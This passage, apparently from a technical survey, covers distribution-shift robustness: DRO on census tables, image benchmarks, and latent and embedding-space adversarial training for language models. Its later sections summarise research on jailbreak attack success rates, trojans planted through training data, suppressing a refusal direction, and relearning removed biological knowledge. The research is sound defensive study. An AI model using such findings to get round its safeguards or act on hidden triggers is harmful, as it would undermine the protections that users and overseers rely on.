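where $p$ and $q$ are the source and target densities. Each source example then gets a weight proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example gets the reverse. If a kind of person is nine times as common in the source, the source examples of that kind get a weight of 0.1 and the target examples 0.9, so both sides contribute equally. The difference between the two weighted average losses measures the Y|X-shift.

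Namkoong describes two artificial covariate shifts. In the first, a model trained on people aged 25 or under was tested on the whole population, and the method attributed the loss to inputs that were new in the target, such as older people. In the second, young people were only overrepresented in the source, and the method attributed a substantial part of the loss to shared inputs being too rare in the source. Reweighting might fix the second problem, but the first requires new labeled data.

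A Y|X-shift accounted for most of the drop in 80% of the 169 real pairs where performance fell significantly. This figure excludes covariate shifts that do little damage, so they may be much more common than it suggests.

Whether a shift counts as a Y|X-shift also depends on which columns the table includes. A model trained on Californian data without language columns did badly in Puerto Rico, where the official languages differ, and adding those columns improved it. To find such gaps, Liu and colleagues fit one model of the labels to each place, then fit a small decision tree to the difference between the two models on shared inputs. For income prediction, the tree identified occupations that require language skills. A missing column has the same effect as an encoder that discards an attribute the label depends on.

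### DRO compared with ordinary methods

Namkoong also reports an analysis of how the target performance of 10,000 DRO models related to model type (linear, neural network or tree-based), the distance that defines the ambiguity set, the radius, the share of the shift due to Y|X, and the method for choosing settings on validation data. Model type mattered most. Tree-based models, which combine many small decision trees, had a far larger advantage than any choice of ambiguity set. The effect of the ambiguity set also differed between predicting income and predicting public health insurance. DRO was unreliable even when judged by its performance in the worst state.

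The theory predicts part of this result. Hu and colleagues proved that, for f-divergence balls, ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error. Changing the ball's radius doesn't change the ranking unless the worst-case error reaches 100%, but a better type of model can lower both errors.

The team also tested whether the worst case resembles real targets. They used the KL-DRO weights to reweight the training examples, then trained two tree-based models, LightGBM and XGBoost, on the result. On the insurance task, performance improved in the worst of 50 target states but dropped a lot across the states overall. The reweighting was conservative in that it protected one state and made most others worse. One weakness of the test is that the KL-DRO weights were computed for a different model, so the reweighted data were not the worst case for the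 trees.

Namkoong concludes that researchers should build ambiguity sets from data on the shifts they expect. In one case study, the source contained people under 25 and the targets were older age groups. The DRO methods perturbed only the columns that differed most between age groups, and performance varied a lot with the number of columns selected. In another, from Nebraska to Louisiana, the relation between income and insurance coverage changed most, and performance again depended heavily on which columns the set allowed to vary. But identifying a changed relation to the label requires target labels, which a user may not have before deployment.

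### Results on other tables

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers a wider range of subjects, with 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation, each with its own shift. Target accuracy rose roughly linearly with source accuracy. Robust methods could narrow the gap between the two, but they lowered source accuracy. The gap was also closely related to changes in label proportions. Transport sets with fixed labels exclude such changes.

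The linear trend seems to conflict with the census results, where source and target performance were correlated only when covariate shift dominated. Namkoong argues that earlier tabular benchmarks contain mainly covariate shifts, and supports this by comparing a source-trained model's loss on the target with the loss of the best model for that target. If the two losses are close, the model has learned most of what it needs from the source data.

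Data can also shift over time. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) discusses the argument that all tabular data is inherently temporal, so tests should split it by time. A random split hides this kind of shift because it puts records from every period in both the training and test sets.

Kim and colleagues report more recent figures for DRO in their study of tabular foundation models, taken from an earlier benchmark. The table gives worst-group accuracies in percent, with groups formed by pairing the label with attributes such as race or sex. The last two columns use income data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan.

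| Method | Five tabular benchmarks | Same state | Another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 44.7 | 63.7 | 62.6 |
| CVaR DRO | 45.6 | 66.4 | 60.9 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 47.8 | 65.0 | 60.9 |
| KL DRO | 43.2 | 65.0 | 61.2 |
| XGBoost | 46.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| TabPFN (pretrained) | 47.9 | 66.8 | 64.2 |

All three DRO methods beat the ordinary network when the state stayed the same but did worse than it in a new state. The differences are only one to three points, about as much as results varied between training runs. Still, it is a bad sign for DRO that its advantage disappeared when the location changed.

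Large-scale pretraining did not solve the problem either. The six best pretrained networks in the study scored 47.5% to 49.3% on the five benchmarks, slightly above XGBoost. In a new state, they scored 64.2% to 64.5%, about the same as XGBoost.

### Whether better features are enough

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested whether features from a language model can reduce Y|X-shifts. They wrote each table row as text, with phrases of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", and fed it to a pretrained encoder based on the language model Mistral-7B. The encoder returned 4,096 features, on which they trained a small neural network. They tested every pairing of 51 source states and 50 targets on three census tasks, 7,650 pairs in all. They compared 22 algorithms, including five DRO methods, in 261,000 configurations.

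For each task, the table shows how often the embeddings came first among the pairs in which the best method beat the second best by more than one percentage point. It also shows the result after further training the small network on 32 labeled examples from the target.

| Task | Embeddings alone | With 32 target examples |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

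The embeddings were often the best option, but on the insurance task other methods did better more than half the time. Even the first column uses some target data, because Zeng and colleagues used 32 target labels to choose settings. The counts also do not measure the size of the gains.

There is a limit to what such features can do. If the encoder gives different rows different features, then

$$Q(y\mid g(x))=Q(y\mid x),$$

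and the same holds for the source. Any change in the labels at a given row is still there after encoding. The language model may know that a certain occupation requires Spanish, but it cannot tell which of two people with identical rows speaks it. Its advantage must come from how the small network generalizes between rows, since people in similar circumstances may lie closer together in the new features.

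Target labels supply information that the source lacks. On the insurance task, training on 32 target labels raised performance by an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points across the worst 500. The average gain on the remaining pairs was therefore only about 0.2 points, so most of the benefit came where the shift was most harmful.

Training on 32 labeled target examples can apparently correct a model, though 32 is far too few to measure accuracy well, since the standard error can be almost nine percentage points. With 64 target labels, training on half and choosing settings with the other half worked better on two of the three tasks than using all 64 to choose settings. The method of further training made little difference.

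Zeng and colleagues also added an embedding of background information about each state. With further training on the target, using a Wikipedia text about the state's economy raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 1.4 points on the insurance task. A small gain is unsurprising because the embedding is the same for everyone in a state, so a network trained on one state cannot learn from that state alone how differences between states matter.

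### Natural shifts in photographs

For images, the standard early study is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020). They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including artificial corruptions, adversarial perturbations and newly collected photographs. Better models usually score higher everywhere, so they measured what they called effective robustness:

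$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)),$$

where $\beta$ gives the target accuracy one would expect of an ordinary model with the same source accuracy. If ordinary models that score 75% on the source typically score 60% on the target, a model that scores 75% and 64% has an effective robustness of four points.

Robustness to artificial changes carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Most techniques tested provided no effective robustness to them, and the main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. This is consistent with the later finding that CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends heavily on having drawings in its training set.

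*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found that source and target accuracy are often so strongly correlated that one predicts the other. The pattern held on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, across many architectures and training settings. Where it holds, a robust training method that lowers source accuracy should also lower target accuracy, unless the resulting model departs from this trend.

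Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for tissue images from different hospitals. The census results also show weaker correlations under strong Y|X-shifts. A linear trend on photographs is therefore no reason to expect one on tabular data with missing columns.

*Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think* (Li, 2023) reports that networks robust to one degree of shift can fail at another. CLIP was sensitive to even very small shifts on new tasks, and pretraining sometimes barely improved accuracy under shift or even reduced it. A test at a single severity is therefore weak evidence of robustness throughout a ball, which contains shifts of every size up to its radius.

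### Perturbing the features of a pretrained network

One of the two methods in the study by Kim and colleagues perturbs features directly, and its ambiguity set also allows Y|X-shifts. The method first draws ten subsets of the training data, by clustering or at random. TabPFN then uses each subset to predict label probabilities for every example. The adversary can mix these ten predictions in any proportions and also move each example's features by up to $\epsilon_1$. As in their group DRO method, only a small part of the network adapts, and the encoder stays fixed.

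Perturbing the features had almost no effect. On the Adult census data, worst-group validation accuracy was 70.43% with no perturbation, 70.44% at a radius of 0.2 and 70.39% at a radius of 1, with a standard deviation of about one point across runs. The method's benefit on Adult therefore seems to come entirely from the label mixtures or from how the researchers selected the final model.

This does not show that feature perturbations are useless in general. The validation data came from the source, and the adversary took only one gradient step per model update. The radius may also have been too small. TabPFN's feature vector has 512 numbers. If their typical size is 1, the vector's length is about 22.6, so moving it by 1 would be a minor change. Kim and colleagues chose a radius of 0.2 after this test and used it for every dataset, so the other results provide no evidence about larger perturbations.

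The label mixtures did make a difference in a new state. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) for the three transfers. "Estimated groups" is the group DRO method that clusters TabPFN's features.

| Transfer | TabPFN | Estimated groups | Label mixtures (clustered subsets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona to Massachusetts | 61.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Massachusetts to Michigan | 71.9 | 66.4 | 70.5 |
| Michigan to Arizona | 59.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |

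Within a single state, the two methods did about equally well on average (71.1% and 71.2%). In a new state, the label mixtures were 3.6 points better. This fits the finding that state transfers mostly involve Y|X-shifts, although three transfers are too few to establish the cause. Both methods did worse than unmodified TabPFN on the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan.

### Predicting accuracy from the size of a shift

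Even a perfectly measured distance can be a poor predictor of target accuracy. For the simplest case, in which only group proportions change, Kim and colleagues prove that

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=d_{\mathrm{TV}}\,\big(R_{\max}-R_{\min}\big)\,A,\qquad -1\le A\le1.$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the share of the data that moves between groups, and $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest group risks. The number $A$ depends on the direction of the change and is positive if the harder groups become more common.

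If group error rates range from 5% to 35% and a fifth of the data changes groups, the overall error rate can rise or fall by up to six percentage points. The size of the shift determines this range, but only its direction determines where in the range the result falls. When the examples within each group also change, the range is usually wider.

Another approach is to construct test sets that imitate the expected shift. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* splits the source data by summary statistics, including the mutual information between variables and how concentrated the classes are. These splits differed much more than random ones and were often more realistic stress tests. When they failed to predict accuracy on the real target, data generated to match the target's summary statistics did predict it. The results suggest that well-chosen summary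 statistics can be more useful than a general-purpose distance for describing a shift, but the user still needs some idea of their values in the target.

### Wrong sets or unfair tests

One possible explanation for DRO's poor record on real shifts is that its uncertainty sets are wrong. Distances such as KL divergence are mathematically convenient, but there is no evidence in census data that other states are spread evenly around California in KL divergence. Real shifts follow a few directions, such as language or the rules for public insurance, while a ball around the training distribution requires robustness to shifts in all other directions too.

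The strongest evidence for this view is an experiment in which Kim and colleagues kept everything but the objective nearly fixed. They adapted the same 8,320 parameters of TabPFN, on the same fixed features, with a chi-squared ball of varying size. In the convention where the divergence equals the variance of the weights, the results on the five benchmarks were:

| Radius | Smallest subpopulation guaranteed to be in the set | Worst-group accuracy |
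|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of the source | 47.3% |
| 0.89 | 53% | 47.2% |
| 4.5 | 18% | 37.8% |
| 32 | 3% | 37.2% |

Enlarging the ball until it covered small minorities lowered accuracy on the worst group by about ten points. Group DRO with estimated groups, adapting the same parameters, reached 72.6%. The choice of set therefore mattered a lot here, which seems to contradict the finding that it matters less than the type of model. Both results can hold if general-purpose balls are all about equally unhelpful, while a set that reflects the structure of the shift is much better.

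The tests may instead have been unfair to DRO. Its guarantee applies only when the target distribution lies in its uncertainty set, and the benchmarks report accuracy without showing that it does. *OoD Bench* (Ye, 2022) distinguishes diversity shift, in which the target has new features, from correlation shift, in which the relation between features and labels changes. Most of the algorithms it tested beat ordinary training on at most one of the two. Averaging results over both can therefore make a method look ineffective even when it works on the kind of shift it was designed for.

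Results also depend on tuning. Group DRO performed poorly on CelebA until Sagawa and colleagues greatly increased the regularization, and Namkoong finds that the method of choosing settings matters a lot. An average over thousands of configurations includes many that no careful user would deploy. Choosing settings for average source accuracy also favors models that trade little of that accuracy for robustness.

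The objection about scope is weaker for f-divergence balls than it first appears, because they can contain moderate Y|X-shifts. Suppose the chance of a positive label falls from $p=0.3$ to $q=0.2$ for every kind of person. The chi-squared divergence is then

$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)}=\frac{0.01}{0.21}\approx0.048,$$

which is well within a ball of radius 0.89. For a classifier with a source error of 20%, the worst-case error at radius 0.048 is about 29%, so the bound is informative as well. Here the target is covered and the guarantee holds, but DRO still has no advantage in worst-case error, by the theorem of Hu and colleagues. For Wasserstein balls the objection is stronger, because fixed labels exclude even a small change in class proportions.

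Group DRO has its best case when the groups are known, because the set then matches the groups used in the evaluation, even if the data come from another state. When Kim and colleagues gave it the true combinations of label, race and sex, its worst-group accuracy in a new state averaged 76.0%, compared with 62.6% for the ordinary network. For the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan, adapting TabPFN with estimated groups had lowered worst-group accuracy by more than five points, but adapting it with the true groups raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.4%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the estimated groups did not match the ones that mattered in Michigan.

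## Perturbing the hidden activations of language models

Group DRO works best with known groups, but developers of language models often can't name the conditions under which a model will misbehave, let alone write prompts that reproduce them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden activations instead of its prompts. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) describes LAT's purpose as robustness to differences between development and deployment that nobody knows precisely beforehand. The goal is not to defend against an attacker who can edit activations.

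### Relaxed adversarial training

The idea grew out of a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which Hubinger (2019) developed in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably and penalizes the model for them. But some of these inputs are impossible to produce during training. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. The adversary can't supply these factors, even though the model could easily check them.

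Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary submit a description of a situation, such as "an input that contains X", instead of a concrete input. An overseer then estimates how likely the description is to apply in deployment and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. Hubinger notes that the first estimate requires a good model of the deployment distribution.

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed a more practical version in which the adversary edits the network's activations. If an activation acts as a switch between good and bad behavior, the adversary can flip it directly, without finding an input that would. This version does not need an overseer's estimates, but it also loses the estimate of what is likely in deployment and instead limits the size of the edit.

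Without a limit on the size of the changes, the adversary always wins, because it can force the model to produce any word by changing the last layers. But a tight limit can exclude the change that matters. A comment on Jermyn's post gives the example of an activation that is very large when the input contains a valid factorization and very small otherwise. An adversary that can change each activation only slightly can't directly switch this one from very small to very large. It would have to find a combination of small changes in earlier activations, which might be as hard as factoring the number.

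### How the training works

The researcher first chooses a layer at which to cut the network into an encoder $g$ and a head $h$. For a prompt $x$, the activations $g(x)$ consist of one vector per token. LAT then solves

$$\min_{g,h}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(h(g(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Each round of training first runs the prompt through the lower layers. The adversary then adjusts the perturbation $\delta_i$ by several steps of gradient ascent on the loss, shrinking it whenever it exceeds the radius $\epsilon$. Finally, the training algorithm holds $\delta_i$ fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss.

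In untargeted latent adversarial training, the adversary only tries to make the correct output less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted form, in which the adversary seeks a specific bad behavior. Each prompt comes with a harmless reply $y_i$ and a harmful reply $\tilde y_i$, and the adversary chooses the perturbation $\delta_i$ to minimize $\ell(h(g(x_i)+\delta_i),\tilde y_i)$. The weight update then makes the harmless reply more likely and the harmful one less likely, despite the perturbation. Training also includes ordinary conversations to preserve general performance. Sheshadri and colleagues usually perturbed four layers, each with its own radius, which they chose by trying several values.

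### Which inputs the objective covers

Limiting the movement of each example gives a $W_\infty$ ball, as in adversarial training on pixels. Suppose training succeeds so well that the loss on every training example stays below $c$ for every allowed perturbation. Take a new prompt $x'$ that calls for the same reply as a training prompt $x$, and whose activations lie within $\epsilon$ of those of $x$. Then $\delta=g(x')-g(x)$ is an allowed perturbation, and

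$$h(g(x)+\delta)=h(g(x')),$$

so the loss on $x'$ is also below $c$. There is no such guarantee for a prompt whose activations are farther than $\epsilon$ from those of every training example.

This argument applies only partly to language models. A perturbation changes the vectors at existing tokens but cannot add tokens, so a prompt longer than every training prompt lies outside the perturbation set at any radius. Sheshadri and colleagues also perturb activations only at the prompt's tokens, but a different prompt would change the activations at the reply's tokens too, because those depend on the tokens before them. If the perturbation is in a middle layer, the argument therefore holds only for the first token of the reply.

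As with other methods that train the encoder, the relevant distance is the one computed with the final weights. The gradient search can also miss the worst perturbation, so a low training loss under attack does not certify robustness, even inside the perturbation ball.

The adversary can also choose activations that no input can produce. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it may let the adversary trigger failures even when developers have no inputs that cause them. They restrict perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch to keep them from moving into irrelevant regions.

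No published radius is known to contain any particular deployment shift, so the case for LAT rests on experiments. Casper and colleagues say the perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

### Failures left out of training

Casper and colleagues tested LAT against new types of attack and trojans, two kinds of failure that the training did not include. Trojans are hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model through its training data and that a particular trigger sets off. They planted eight trojans in each model, then trained it further on clean data. They compared LAT with random perturbations of the same layer and with adversarial training on inputs, which for text meant perturbing the word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the network.

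The image model was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the text classifier had to recognize descriptions of people being injured. For each method, the researchers varied the radius and plotted a curve of the best available trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness. The table shows how much more LAT improved the area under this curve than adversarial training on inputs did.

| Task | Held-out failure | Advantage of LAT |
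|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 18 other types of attack | 68% |
| Image classification | Trojans triggered by a patch | 68% |
| Image classification | Trojans triggered by a natural feature | 1.5% |
| Text classification | Misleading examples written by people | 1.1% |
| Text classification | Trojans | 1.0% |

The large gains are all on images. Adversarial training on pixels was a weak baseline there because it often made the model more vulnerable to the other attacks.

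For text generation, Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text containing trojans, then on desirable text alone. When the text came from the BeaverTails dataset, LAT was better than embedding-space training at making the model forget harmful text but worse at removing trojans. When it came from Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected replies, LAT was better at removing trojans, but no method could make the model forget the rejected replies without also making it forget the preferred ones, probably because the two were so similar. With some settings, all three methods strengthened the trojans.

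Casper and colleagues report these results for the best layer, which they chose partly by its robustness. Someone who doesn't know which failures to expect can't choose a layer this way. They also report that LAT was less predictable than adversarial training on inputs and took more effort to configure.

### Targeting a known behavior

Sheshadri and colleagues' method requires more knowledge of the failure, since someone has to supply examples of the harmful replies. On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate of six types of attack was 19.6% for the original model and 6.0% after ordinary training to refuse. Adding embedding-space training and LAT lowered it to 1.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The Llama-3 experiments do not separate the effects of LAT and embedding-space training, but on Llama-2, adding LAT to embedding-space training improved robustness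 on average.

The trojan experiments are closer to an unforeseen shift, because training did not use the triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with planted triggers and scored their replies with a reward model that gives safer replies higher scores. In four of the models, ordinary preference training left the scores on triggered prompts between −8.7 and −1.3, while adding LAT raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. The researchers knew roughly what the bad behavior was but not what would trigger it, which is the situation LAT is meant for.

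They also tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. The original model answered 62.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. A standard removal method lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%. But retraining on just two examples for up to 20 steps raised the scores to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but did not erase it. Robustness within the activation ball does not guarantee robustness to retraining, because retraining changes the weights.

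### How LAT changes refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied what untargeted LAT does inside Llama-2-7B-chat. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends mostly on one direction in its activations. Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread this tendency over more directions.

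LAT changed how the model's activations differed between paired harmful and harmless instructions, concentrating the differences in fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in these differences in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding-space training.

They then suppressed each model's refusal direction and measured how often it still refused 520 harmful requests. The model with embedding-space training refused 38.1% of them, the original 20.4% and the LAT model 16.9%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but LAT was clearly worse than embedding-space training. The direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective against all three models. The LAT model was somewhat more robust to directions taken from other models, but Abbas and colleagues do not consider this improvement definitive.

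LAT did not help against suppressing a direction, even though suppression also changes the activations. The suppression affected every layer and token, while the training had perturbed only the fourth layer. The result covers one model and one type of intervention, but it shows that training against bounded perturbations of one layer does not necessarily protect against other changes to the activations.

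### Perturbing the embeddings

Embedding-space training is LAT with the cut at the very start of the network. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a link between its radius and robustness to changed inputs. They study a simplified transformer that receives $N$ worked examples of a linear regression problem and has to solve a new one. An attacker moves the inputs of $M$ of the examples by up to $\rho$ each. After training with an embedding radius of $\epsilon$, the worst-case risk is at most of order

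$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}+1,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions.

A larger $\epsilon$ lowers the bound, so perturbing embeddings can provably help against perturbed inputs. But the second term remains however large $\epsilon$ is, and the effect of a given $\epsilon$ on the first term depends on the scale of the embeddings. Fu and Wang used a radius of 0.05 for real language models. If the smallest singular value were 1, this radius would lower the first term by less than 0.001%. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the size of the gains in practice, and it doesn't cover new subjects or languages.

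Both the gains and the drawbacks were large. The table shows the success rate of GCG, an automated attack, and how often a judge preferred the model's answers on ordinary requests to those of an older reference model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success: before | Attack success: after | Preferred answers: before | Preferred answers: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
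| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

Fu and Wang's own method adds a penalty that keeps the singular values close together. It raised the preference rate to 65.1% for Vicuna and 29.1% for Mistral but lowered it to 29.7% for Llama-3.1.

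In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) combine embedding perturbations with reweighting of the training examples. After the adversary perturbs each example, the method gives more weight to those with the highest losses, within limits set by a KL ball. On Mistral-7B, this lowered the average attack success rate of one existing method from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version brought the rate to zero, but the model's score on simple harmless queries fell to 65%. The reweighting cannot add prompts missing from the training data, and the robustness tests used only harmful requests and attacks.

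### Natural prompts outside the training set

Prompts missing from the training data may be the more serious problem. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of error: failing to find the worst perturbation near a training example, and training on examples that cover too little of natural language. They argue that existing methods reduce only the first, which is why models that withstand elaborate attacks may still fail when someone rewords or translates a request.

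To fix this, they generate more varied training prompts with a diffusion language model, which can produce prompts to match a given reply, and then apply embedding-space training to those prompts. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviors, in percent. The last column shows the compliance rate on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting excessive refusal.

| Training | GCG attack | BoN attack | Generated prompts | Any of five attacks | XSTest |
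|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding-space | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Generated prompts and embedding-space | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

LAT almost eliminated one attack but hardly affected the success of the generated prompts. One would expect this if those prompts lie outside the perturbation radius around the training examples, although nobody measured the distances. Training on generated prompts without perturbations had roughly the opposite effect. Only the combination did well on both, so perturbations seem to complement broader data rather than replace it. The comparison somewhat favors the combined method, which was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator as the test prompts.

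Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues also prove that the risk on generated prompts differs from the risk on natural ones by at most $2M\eta$, where $M$ is the highest possible loss and $\eta$ is the average total variation distance between the generated and natural prompts for a given reply. The bound is vacuous once $\eta$ reaches 1/2. As with other learned sets, the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. They set the perturbation radius to infinity and limited only the number of search steps, so training does not use a well-defined ball in embedding space.

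### Shifts other than attacks

Researchers have rarely tested LAT or embedding-space training on ordinary distribution shifts. Published work from 2025 and 2026 focuses on harmful requests and attacks, and there seem to be no tests on long contexts, agent tasks or new professional domains.

The clearest test of a change in language is from Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books and then tested it in Spanish. On a scale of familiarity with the books, the original model scored 0.683. Training without LAT lowered the score to 0.038, and adding LAT lowered it to 0.012. The forgetting carried over to Spanish almost completely even without LAT, which left little room for improvement. LAT helped more in the biology experiment, where the format changed from documents in training to multiple-choice questions in testing.

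Two projects test a larger change in content. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applies LAT to 66 statements about personality traits, with no harmful requests in training, so every harmful request is a new kind of input. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) similarly perturbs activations to make the model agree with undesirable statements, then trains it to resist. Success on harmful requests would be evidence of generalization, but the perturbation radius would explain it only if those requests produced activations close to those of the personality statements.

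Perturbing embeddings may also help on tasks unrelated to safety. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that FreeLB, an earlier method of this kind, improves generalization in most scenarios. But the lower preference and compliance rates above show that training against harmful replies can make models worse on ordinary requests.

### How far a typo moves the activations

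One way to judge a radius is to measure how far real changes to a prompt move the activations. *Latent Undertow* (2026) does this for typos that replace a letter with one from a neighboring key. These typos leave the number of tokens unchanged, so a perturbation could in principle represent them. Across three models, a typo rotated the activation vector at its position by 43° to 56° on average, compared with a baseline of 34.6° between different prompts. The vector's length hardly changed.

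A rotation by an angle $\theta$ moves a vector of length $\|z\|$ by a distance of

$$2\,\|z\|\,\sin(\theta/2).$$

The typos therefore moved the activations by roughly 0.73 to 0.94 times their length. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses LAT with a radius of 2.0 at four layers, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a radius of 6.0. Even if the limit applies to each token separately, a radius of 2.0 covers such a movement only if the activation vector's length is below about 2.1 to 2.7, and a radius of 6.0 only if it is below about 6.4 to 8.2. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, a length of 8.2 means a typical magnitude of only 0.13 per number.

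Whether activations are this small depends on the model and the layer, and no published study appears to compare such movements with a LAT radius on the same model. A proper comparison should also measure the distance to the nearest training example, which may not be the same prompt without the typo. If typical activations are much longer than this, even a single typo could move a prompt outside the ball. The model could still handle that prompt, since language models usually cope well with typos, but the training objective would not be the reason.
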